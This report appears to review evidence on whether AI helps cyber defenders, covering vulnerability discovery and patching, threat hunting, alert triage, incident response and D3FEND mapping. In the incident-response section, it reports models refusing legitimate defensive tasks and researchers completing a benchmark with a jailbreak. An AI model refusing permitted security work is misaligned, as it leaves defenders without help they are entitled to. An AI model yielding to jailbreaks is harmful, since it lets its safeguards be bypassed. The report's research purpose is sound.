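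Several systems also stopped working partway through the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The teams found real flaws as well as planted ones. ARPA-H counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches, while the later analysis counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched. The teams continued after the final, when DARPA offered more prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA awarded $830,000 for this work.

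### BountyBench

While the AI Cyber Challenge tested whole systems, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested finding, exploiting and patching separately, on the same 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. Organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485 for the report of each flaw, a reward known as a bug bounty. Eight AI agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Task | What the agent starts with | How it passes | Best score |
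|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code and a running copy of the system | Its attack works now but fails once a known flaw has a patch, or it breaks something the system must keep doing | 12.5% |
| Exploit | The same, plus the full report of one flaw | Its attack works before the patch and fails after it | 67.5% |
| Patch | The same, plus details of one flaw | A known attack stops working and the system still passes its tests | 90% |

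One of the flaws let any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another organisation's project, because the program never checked who owned it. To pass Detect, an agent had to find this flaw in the code and use it to delete a project. Passing Patch required only the missing check, which one agent added by extending a single line.

The 90% score on Patch applies to flaws that a person has already found and described. The agent that scored best on Detect, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the model o3, also scored 90% on Patch. If its chance of patching a flaw didn't depend on how hard the flaw was to find, it would have found and patched about 11% of the 40 flaws on its own, or four or five. That estimate may be too high, because many patches in the AI Cyber Challenge passed the automatic checks but failed human review. Zhang, Ji and colleagues also warn that a patch could pass their tests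 and still break something else or leave part of the flaw in place.

BountyBench also has no defender without AI to compare against, so its scores belong in the map as capability in a test. They also need a date, because the agents are from early 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a newer test of finding and patching security bugs, the best model scored 80% in November, and several cheap models came within about five points. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the rise from 12.5% to 80% doesn't measure progress. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* has a cleaner comparison, but for attack. On its tasks of exploiting programs that run on a blockchain, one OpenAI model scored 33.3%, and another released about six months later scored 71.0%.

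### Project Glasswing and the backlog of fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. It called this Project Glasswing. After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

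Mozilla provides the most complete case because its result includes both a baseline and the fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably received the fixes soon afterwards. But the baseline also used AI, so the tenfold difference compares two generations of AI and doesn't measure the gain over a team working without AI.

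Most partners' fixes to their own products are invisible from outside. Anthropic's scans of open-source software are public, because the company keeps a running count. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
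| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers without outside review, so not all reported flaws are among the confirmed ones. It also has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet reported, for lack of capacity.

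Critics give a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 of them added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers had since released a fix, whether or not they had replied. Anthropic's count is the better measure of fixes, and it shows faster progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's early September figure as 421, so maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in the next two months. But the number of candidates rose by 11,813 over the same period, so the backlog grew on either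 count.

Validation takes up much of the time and remains necessary despite a high confirmation rate. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate to include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers can confirm a much smaller share. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

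Every bad report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a good one. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers, mostly volunteers, receiving many AI-written reports that lack detail and don't point to real errors in the code. AI could therefore reduce the number of flaws a project fixes while increasing the number reported to it. Anthropic says some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

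Claude is also weak at ranking findings by severity. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. When Claude rates nearly everything as severe, its ratings are little help to a maintainer who has to choose which ten of a hundred findings to fix.

Organizations fix vulnerabilities faster when they find them in their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product for businesses used a generally available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this mainly to companies fixing their own software. Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. KIberblick's small scanning project reproduces each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. This evidence is suggestive at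 best because it involves only 15 projects.

Writing the patch seems to be a small part of the delay. In DARPA's final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to produce one. Anthropic reported in May that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. People had to check and release those patches. The average can only cover flaws that already had a patch, so the full wait was probably longer.

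### Why a flaw found can help attackers

A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed remains as dangerous to users as before, and it can become more dangerous as more people learn about it at each later step. In an open-source project, the patch is public, so an attacker can compare the code before and after, see what the maintainers corrected, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

BountyBench gives a rough measure of how much such information helps. A custom agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at 5% of the tasks when it had to find the flaw itself, and at 67.5% when it had the full report. A patch probably helps an attacker less than a report, which includes steps for reproducing the problem. When the agents were told only the type of weakness, the bounty value of the flaws that all eight agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

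Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses cases in which maintainers have fixed a flaw in the development version of their code but not in a released version. Attackers can read the fix, but users of the released version have nothing to install. Bressers notes that looking for these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Others can also find the same flaw independently. Garrity counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could have found those flaws the same way, and the longer a confirmed flaw waits in a queue, the more likely an attacker is to find it.

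Disclosure deadlines are meant to shorten the queue of unpatched flaws. Anthropic now gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. From January 2027 it will aim for 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it. A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but if they miss it, their users face a public flaw with no patch. Maintainers have so far patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

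There is little sign yet that attackers are exploiting these flaws heavily. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found known attacks on two. That number could rise, because many attacks go unnoticed and most of Anthropic's findings are still secret. But the low count also implies that most fixes, even when users install them promptly, remove flaws that nobody would have exploited.

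Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure often run highly customised equipment, struggle to test patches on it, and sometimes can't patch it. For them, the systems built for DARPA's challenge may be more useful for checking that a fix is safe than for finding more flaws.

### Access rights, configuration and segmentation

Other measures under Protect can limit the damage before a patch is available. An organisation can remove access that employees don't need (PR.AA-05), configure its systems securely (PR.PS-01), or divide its network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest (PR.IR-01). Anthropic recommends secure default settings and multi-factor authentication because neither depends on any single patch arriving in time.

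For all three outcomes, the guidance on using AI contains only proposals, such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's suggestion to use it to find accounts with too much access. Anthropic's advice on settings and logins isn't about AI. A map of measured gains should mark these cells "no study found".

Useful measurements would not be hard to define. A study of access rights could count how many unnecessary permissions administrators remove per hour with existing tools and with AI, and how often they remove access that someone needs. A study of segmentation could count how many machines an intruder could reach from one infected laptop before and after the change. The number of reachable machines is close to something an attacker cares about, so it would be easier to convert into a net balance than a count of flaws found.

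### Counting a shared ability once

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to search the same code, but faster discovery may not help them equally. After finding a flaw, a defender still has six steps to go, while an attacker only has to write an exploit and reach a machine that lacks the fix. So if a new model doubles the speed of discovery, and an analyst enters this as a defensive gain under ID.RA-01 and as attacker uplift at the exploitation stage, the two don't necessarily cancel out.

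A company can install fixes faster with AI and still be less safe if attackers speed up more. In an invented example, if neither side used AI, the company would install the fix for a flaw on day 90, 30 days before attackers had a working exploit on day 120. With the same AI on both sides, the fix arrives 60 days sooner, on day 30, but the exploit arrives 110 days sooner, on day 10, which leaves the company exposed for 20 days.

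The opposite mistake is to count one flaw as two defensive gains, under ID.RA-01 for finding it and under PR.PS-02 for installing the fix.

The following rule avoids both errors. Enter the discovery ability once, in a shared row that belongs to neither side, with the model, the date and who can use it. Then take each flaw on each system and record what came first:

- If the organisation installed the fix first, count a gain for the defender, provided the fix would have come later or never without AI.
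- If a successful attack came first, count uplift for the attacker, provided the attack would not have happened without AI.
- If neither has happened yet, count nothing.

A flaw on a given system can fall under only one of these headings at a time, so it can't be counted twice. The total excludes the figures for discovery, validation and patch writing, but they stay in the map, labelled as capability, to show where the process gets stuck.

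BountyBench's Exploit score also belongs in the shared row. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out that organisations do the same work as attackers when they reproduce a reported flaw to check that it is real. Patch is the most clearly defensive of the three tasks.

The access entry in the shared row matters because it can change while the model stays the same. Glasswing gave defenders a head start by restricting who could use Mythos Preview. In August Anthropic put a successor, Mythos 5, into its scanning product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive the model's output without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing and its programme for vetted security professionals into three tiers of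 access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. An April estimate of the defenders' lead would now be out of date, especially as cheap models have come close to the best ones on tests such as CyberBench.

### From 1,000 flaws to 105 installed fixes

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model reports 1,000 flaws in open-source software, and a hospital group uses every affected program. The table shows what happens to the flaws over 90 days.

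| Step | Flaws left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,000 | |
| Validation | 700 | 200 weren't real and 100 were duplicates |
| Ranking | 400 | 300 were too minor, or in code that attackers can't reach |
| Patch writing | 240 | 160 are still waiting for a maintainer |
| Patch testing | 210 | 30 patches failed or broke something |
| Release | 180 | 30 fixes aren't in the versions the hospitals use |
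| Installation | 110 | The hospitals haven't installed 70 |
| Installed before exploitation | 105 | Attackers used 5 before the update |

The hospitals have 105 fixes in place in time. Suppose older tools and other researchers would have produced 45 of them by then anyway. The defensive gain is then 60 fixes, or 6% of the number in the first row.

Those 60 fixes may have prevented far fewer than 60 break-ins. If attackers would have used one in 20 of the flaws, the fixes prevented three break-ins. If two of the five successful attacks happened only because a public patch showed the attackers where to look, the net reduction across the hospitals is one.

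Finding more flaws would barely help the hospitals. With 2,000 flaws in the first row and the same maintainers, there would still be about 240 patches and 105 fixes in time, although the maintainers might be able to choose more dangerous flaws to work on. If the maintainers instead had enough help to patch all 400 flaws that passed the ranking step, and the later steps kept the same proportions, the hospitals would get 175 fixes in time.

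## Measured gains in detection, response and recovery

Detect, Respond and Recover cover what defenders do after an attacker gets in. The best evidence of a defensive gain is for triage. In a Microsoft trial, analysts with an AI agent found roughly three to six and a half times as many malicious emails per minute of work as analysts without one. Models do far worse at searching raw logs for an intruder without a starting point. No study seems to have measured whether AI helps organisations restore their systems sooner or lose less data.

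### From noticing an intruder to restoring systems

Suppose an attacker steals a hospital accountant's password and logs in at 3 a.m. Someone has to notice the login, decide whether it matters, reconstruct what happened and act on it. The evidence for each of these four tasks is very different, though people often group them as "detection and response". The table also covers restoration, which comes afterwards.

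| Task | In the example | Nearest CSF outcomes | Evidence of a gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Picking the login out of the day's logs | DE.CM-01 and DE.CM-03, monitoring networks and user activity | Test scores, with no comparison to existing tools |
| Deciding | Ruling out that the accountant is just travelling | DE.AE-02, or RS.MA-02 for a reported incident | Randomised trials |
| Reconstructing | Finding out how the attacker got the password and what they opened | RS.AN-03, establishing what happened and why | Test scores, one set with a conventional scanner for comparison |
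| Acting | Cancelling the password and removing any backdoor | RS.MI-01 and RS.MI-02, containing and eradicating incidents | Test scores for written plans |
| Restoring | Bringing back altered patient records from a backup | The RC.RP outcomes | No study found |

A tool can be good at one task and bad at the one before it. For example, it might correctly explain a 3 a.m. login once someone points it out, but fail to find that login in the log. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides defensive work even more finely, into seven stages, because researchers treat threat hunting, forensics and root-cause analysis as separate abilities.

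### Hunting through raw logs

Threat hunting is the hardest form of detection because it means searching for intruders that no alarm has reported. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests models on this task using recordings of 106 real attack procedures. In each hunt, the model queries a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. It must submit the exact time of every malicious event without knowing how many there are.

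To pass Chona and colleagues' test, a model had to find at least half the malicious events under every ATT&CK tactic. None of the five models they tested in April 2026 passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events and reached 50% on five of 13 tactics, while the other four didn't reach 50% on any.

A larger run with 11 models gave similar results. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at an average cost of $17.98 per hunt, and GPT-5 found 2.24% at an average of $1.07. Each hunt allowed 50 queries, but some models stopped before using them all because they wrongly treated the hunt as complete.

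Press coverage of the same run often gives a much higher figure. Security Today (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, and 63% for its best tactic. Averaging over tactics could explain most of the difference. If a model finds nine of 10 malicious events for one tactic and 20 of 990 for another, it averages 46% per tactic but has found only 2.9% of all the events.

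Neither figure measures how many intrusions a defender would catch. One correctly flagged event can be enough to start an investigation, so a model that finds 4% of events might still expose a larger share of attacks. The benchmark also doesn't compare models with human analysts or existing tools. Chona and colleagues derived the correct answers from detection rules written in Sigma, a common format, so a company already running those rules would presumably catch many of the same events without a language model.

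Simbian, which released the benchmark, sells security operations software and argues that models need a harness, meaning surrounding software that supplies context and keeps an investigation going. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that a model alone isn't enough, though its argument may still be right. Newer models have come out since April, so the scores probably understate what a defender could get now. The monitoring cells can include these scores as evidence of capability in a test, but the size of the gain is unknown.

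### Why models score higher on set questions

Models look much better when they are asked specific questions about an attack. Most tests of this kind measure how well a model reconstructs the attack, and they give it a lot of help.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* by simulating eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems and collecting 57 tables of logs. They drew a graph connecting each security alert to the things it mentioned, such as user accounts and internet addresses, and picked two alerts for each question. The model gets the first alert and two things connected to it, and has to find something connected to the second. In one question, the answer is an account's security identifier. The shortest route is to look up the user's ID and use it to find the account, but the model first has to work out how the tables are laid out.

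A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 for finding the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, so it fully answered at most 61% of the questions and probably fewer.

Wu and colleagues also varied what was in the database. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 with only the logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. It did best when the database contained only what existing detection rules had flagged, without the ordinary activity recorded in the raw logs. This partly reflects how the researchers wrote the questions. Every answer comes from an alert, so an attack that triggered no alert could not have produced a question.

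*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark of 25 incidents and 229 questions built from exercises that train junior analysts. The model receives a description of the incident, the evidence files and a list of suitable tools with instructions, and answers the questions one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.7% and GPT-5 80.7%, but they answered every question correctly in only eight and five incidents, respectively.

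These two kinds of score are compatible. A model that answers 82% of questions correctly, with about nine questions per incident, would complete only about four of 25 incidents if its mistakes were independent. Sonnet 4.5 completed eight, so its mistakes cluster in the same incidents. Jajodia and colleagues found that one failure often causes later ones. For example, a model that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer any questions about what the PDF does.

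They also removed hints from the original questions, and in their examples removing a single word could change whether a model answered correctly. One question asked for the web address of "the PHP file" an attacker had visited, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it by searching for PHP files. When the question asked only whether the attacker had visited an address pointing to a file, the model searched for other file types and missed it. Removing a hint could also help. When a question assumed that someone had scanned the network, GPT-4o-mini named the machine under attack as the scanner. It chose correctly when the question first asked whether any scan had taken place.

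| Benchmark | What the model gets | What it has to work out | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A threat briefing and raw logs | Which events are malicious, how many there are and when to stop | 4.49% of events |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A starting alert, two related clues, a question, and logs that include other alerts | How the tables are laid out and how the clues connect | 0.606 out of 1 |
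| SIABench | A description, evidence files, recommended tools and a series of questions | Which evidence answers each question | 81.7% on average, with 8 of 25 incidents complete |

The scores use different scales and different data, so the gap between 4% and 82% doesn't measure how much harder hunting is than answering questions. But a question helps the model by confirming or suggesting that something happened, narrowing down where to look, and describing the answer well enough for the model to recognise it and stop. An analyst reviewing a normal day's logs has none of this help, and on most days the correct conclusion is that nothing happened.

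More recent models have come close to full marks on some fixed sets of questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), a cost comparison, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points on a public set of investigations from the software company Splunk. For 23 of the 31 questions, the model was given context from earlier questions. Some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs, probably because the answers had been online for years. Jajodia and colleagues checked for this problem by testing GPT-5 on exercises published after its training data ended. It answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, so memorised answers can't explain all of its success.

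Meta's CyberSOCEval tests models with multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, which gives them answers to choose from. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises it for turning defenders' tasks into exams. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, notes that defence has fewer benchmarks than attack, and that developers can tune an agent to a fixed format or a narrow definition of success.

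### Sorting real alerts from false ones

Deciding whether an alert matters seems to be easier for models than hunting. Jajodia and colleagues gave four models 135 network alerts, 55 of which came from real attacks. These are the combined results from their two data sets:

| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alarms mistaken for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
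| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 12 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 34 of 80 |

Real attacks made up 41% of this set, a far higher share than in most analysts' queues. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate is low.

Here is an example with invented figures. A company's systems record 100,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious. Its analysts can open 120 alerts a day, in random order, and always recognise a real attack. The old detector flags 60% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. A new AI detector has better recall (the share of malicious events it flags), at 90%, but it also flags 1% of harmless events.

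| Set-up | Malicious events flagged | False alarms | Alerts opened | Malicious events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 12 | 100 | All 112 | 12 |
| New detector | 18 | 1,000 | 120 of 1,018 | 2 |

The new detector catches half as many malicious events again, but the analysts find only a sixth as many as before. They have time for 12% of the alerts, so they open about 12% of the 18 real ones. In general, while there are more alerts than the analysts can open:

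Malicious events found = malicious events flagged × (alerts analysts can open ÷ total alerts)

The new detector can raise at most 180 alerts and still match the old one, because 18 × 120 ÷ 180 = 12. Up to 162 of those can be false alarms, or about one for every 600 harmless events.

An AI triage tool could make the new detector worthwhile by filtering its alerts before the analysts see them. With Sonnet 4.5's error rates from SIABench, about 18 real alerts and 88 false ones would remain. The analysts could open all of them and find nearly all 18 malicious events. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates, about 440 alerts would remain, and the analysts would find only four malicious events. The gain from better detection therefore depends on how well the company triages the alerts.

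The SIABench error rates may not hold for another company's alerts. Eighty false alarms are too few to show that GPT-5 never makes this mistake, since a model with a 3% error rate would have about a 9% chance of getting all 80 right. Random order is also a pessimistic assumption, because the analysts would lose much less if the new detector could rank the most likely attacks first.

### Trials with analysts

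The most informative trial tested this kind of ranking. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report, much like the phishing tool that fits RS.MA-02. He assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups at random:

- 52 analysts had no agent and got their emails in random order.
- 56 analysts got the emails the agent considered malicious first, and saw its verdicts and reasons.
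- 59 analysts got the same order without knowing that AI was involved.

Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and 11 of the 93 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono gave some emails false verdicts to see whether analysts would notice.

Bono calculated that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts who didn't. That figure assumes that the agent is perfectly accurate, that 12% of the emails are malicious, and that the agent closes every email it considers harmless. With a less accurate agent and 20% malicious emails, the factor fell to 3.1.

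Bono attributes 83% of the gain to filtering, which reduces the number of emails analysts read, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If 12 emails in 100 are malicious and analysts see only those 12, they will find about eight times as many malicious emails per email opened, even without other help from the agent. When analysts went through the whole queue, those with the agent took 50.5 seconds per email and those without it took 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

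The unsorted queue is also a weak baseline, since many companies already have rules that move suspicious emails up.

Closing emails automatically can let more malicious ones through. In Bono's less favourable scenario, the agent wrongly clears one malicious email in five. If people check only what it flags, they catch about 70% of all malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent. After adjusting for experience, Bono found no statistically significant difference, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop of a few percentage points.

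Analysts would catch more malicious emails if they also checked the ones the agent cleared. In the trial, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those emails. They missed the other 46%, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. Bono takes this difference as a reason to skip the second check, because people tend to agree with the agent. On these figures, however, checking everything would raise the overall catch rate from 70% to about 81%, though it would use up most of the time saved.

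Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the analysts used a survey platform instead of their normal systems. Still, the trial had random assignment, professional analysts and a stated baseline, so the mapping can list a measured gain of about 3 to 6.5 times under RS.MA-02 for this one kind of triage.

Microsoft's older studies are mainly of historical interest. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that in a 2023 trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant with 149 novices, those with the tool were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate. According to the survey, Microsoft evaluated its own product without blinding, and nobody has independently replicated the result. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports a 61% cut in completion time on free-response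 tasks, but those tasks involved troubleshooting logins and devices.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) reports that, in live operations, companies that adopted Microsoft's assistant resolved incidents in about 30% less time. The companies chose whether to adopt it, so the assistant may not account for the whole difference.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the newest field study, has no comparison group. Researchers spent more than a year inside a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems, and built an AI companion for handling its tickets. Analysts used it for the last four months and reused its output in their closing reports in over 90% of cases. They also trusted it more as they adapted it to their needs. Reuse is a good sign that the output was helpful, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were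 correct. In Bono's study, analysts often accepted the agent's wrong verdicts.

### Minutes saved, alerts closed and intrusions stopped

Saving analysts' time, closing more alerts and stopping more intrusions are different outcomes, and a gain in one doesn't necessarily lead to a gain in the next. Suppose a team handles 300 alerts a day at ten minutes each, and a tool cuts the time to six minutes. This saves 20 hours of work a day. The team could close 500 alerts a day if it spent all of those hours on alerts, but it would still close 300 if it spent them on other work.

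Reviewing the extra 200 alerts stops an intrusion only if one of them is real, an analyst recognises it, and someone acts before the attacker finishes. If one alert in 2,000 reveals an intrusion, analysts recognise 80% of those, and half the responses come in time, the saved hours let analysts stop about one more intrusion every 25 days. None of the trials measured whether the response came in time.

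The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. A tool that finds more attacks may take more of the analysts' time, because a false alarm can take minutes to dismiss, while a real intrusion can take days to investigate. Analysts in Bono's study spent 53% longer on each malicious email when they had the agent, which is probably a good use of their time. A falling average time to resolution could mean that a team is working faster or that it is opening more trivial cases.

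### Acting on an incident

The best test of the later tasks measures what agents recommend after a break-in. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk and the alerts and scan results from a security product. The agents had to report what happened and write a plan for fixing it. Between 30% and 40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts, and the rest left only traces on the disk.

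Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, with 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for its plans. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. All 23 models scored lower on planning than on finding problems, and none found and fixed every problem on any server. They usually suggested a correct first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but often omitted the next ones, such as changing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outbound connection or checking that the company's service still worked.

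An incomplete plan can be worth much less than its score. If an attacker has left four backdoors and the plan removes three, the plan earns most of the points, but the attacker can still get back in through the fourth.

Wang and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons between AI models and a conventional scanner. For detecting persistence mechanisms (changes an attacker makes to survive a reboot or clean-up), the scanner scored 2.1%, Opus 4.7 scored 67.8%, and the best model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored 79.0%. On vulnerabilities, the scanner scored 50.0%, higher than several models. For RS.AN-03, this is some evidence of a gain over a scanner, but not over a human investigator, because no people took the test.

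The scores for RS.MI-02 are weaker evidence because nobody carried out the agents' plans. Three language models graded the plans, including Opus 4.7, which also took the test. In practice, response time also depends on people. Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents often need human approval, while offensive agents tend to be more autonomous.

Safety restrictions can also stop a model from helping defenders. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten SecRespond servers, which contained a self-spreading malicious software package, so its overall scores cover only nine. GPT-5 treated some of the SIABench questions as policy violations, and Jajodia and colleagues had to finish their test with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A company that relies on a model during a real incident would need to know beforehand whether the model will refuse.

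### Recovery has no measured gain yet

For the Recover function, no study appears to have compared how long organisations take to restore their systems, or how much data they lose, with and without AI. Several papers report shorter "recovery times", but they don't measure restoration.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) reports recovery times up to 22% shorter with its planning method than with leading language models. A comparison with other AI models doesn't show how much an organisation would gain over its existing recovery procedures.

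*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) calculates recovery time by counting actions rather than measuring elapsed time. Each action in a plan adds one unit, and an action that GPT-5.2 labels unnecessary adds one more. A plan that never reaches recovery is assigned 20 units. A five-step plan that reaches recovery without unnecessary actions therefore has a recovery time of five, whether the steps take ten minutes or three days. The score also excludes the time the system takes to write the plan, which averaged 20 minutes for a five-step plan.

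SecRespond comes closer to real systems, but its plans mostly cover removing the attacker and fixing weaknesses. Removing malware from a server does not by itself restore lost data, such as patient records.

A direct test would be fairly easy to arrange, because many organisations already rehearse restoring from backups. Researchers could randomly assign similar teams to work with or without an AI assistant, using the same backups and recovery tools. They could record how many hours each service takes to work again, how much data is lost, and how many restored systems still contain the attacker's changes. The last measure matters because a team can restore systems faster by not checking for those changes.

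Until someone runs such a test, the restoration cells under RC.RP should be marked "no study found", meaning that the gain is unknown, not zero.

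## Assigning AI tools to D3FEND countermeasures

Assigning an AI tool to a D3FEND countermeasure records what the tool does to an email, a file or a credential, which a CSF outcome does not specify. This works well for tools that inspect, block or change something themselves, but badly for tools that mainly save analysts' time, because D3FEND has no entries for most supporting work.

### From a product to a countermeasure

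The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down each thing the tool does as a verb and a system object, such as "reads the text of an incoming email". One product may need several lines, because many of the technologies that Kaloroumakis and Smith studied contained more than one technique.
2. Pick the narrowest D3FEND technique whose definition covers the action. If none of the narrower techniques fits, use the broader one above them.
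3. Record whether the AI performs the countermeasure or only helps people run it. It performs the countermeasure if the AI itself does what the definition describes.
4. Attach the evidence, with its baseline, unit and date, to the technique whose result the study measured.

Starting from a verb and an object avoids the need for product categories, which tend to follow the intended buyer or the form of the product. It also exposes loose matches. *Quarantine policies*, a page from the cloud security company Wiz, describes rules for isolating compromised files and systems but assigns them to Message Analysis and Credential Eviction, though nothing it describes involves reading messages or cancelling credentials. "Isolates a file" is much closer to Content Quarantine.

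MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* page has two tools for finding candidate techniques: a spreadsheet that lists every technique with its definition, and an extractor that identifies techniques in pasted text. A vendor's product description may mention features that don't use the AI, so someone still has to compare each suggested technique with its definition.

The record should also include the version of D3FEND's ontology, the data that defines its techniques. MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* lists 1.6.0, dated 31 August 2026, as the latest ontology version, and numbers website versions separately. MITRE changed how it builds technique identifiers in December 2025, so identifiers in an older map may not match the current list.

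### A phishing filter that quarantines mail

Suppose a company adds a language model to its mail system. The model reads each incoming email, and the mail server quarantines any that the model classifies as phishing.

| Action | D3FEND technique | Tactic | What performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the email for signs of fraud | Message Analysis (D3-MA) | Detect | The AI model |
| Keeps the email out of the inbox | Email Filtering (D3-EF) | Isolate | The mail server, using the model's verdict |
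| Holds the email for checking | Content Quarantine (D3-CQ) | Isolate | The mail server |

A model that looks for fraud in a message's text belongs under Message Analysis, a broad technique, because nothing narrower fits. The only two techniques MITRE lists below it assess reputation, either the sender's or that of the server that relayed the message.

The tactic also depends on when the email is blocked or deleted. MITRE's *Email Filtering* distinguishes filtering, which stops an email from reaching the inbox, from deleting one that has already arrived. The latter is Email Removal (D3-ER), which belongs to the Evict tactic. MITRE's *Email Removal* says this can still stop a user from running malware or replying to a phishing attempt. If the company delivered emails first and deleted the bad ones a minute later, the same model would support Evict instead.

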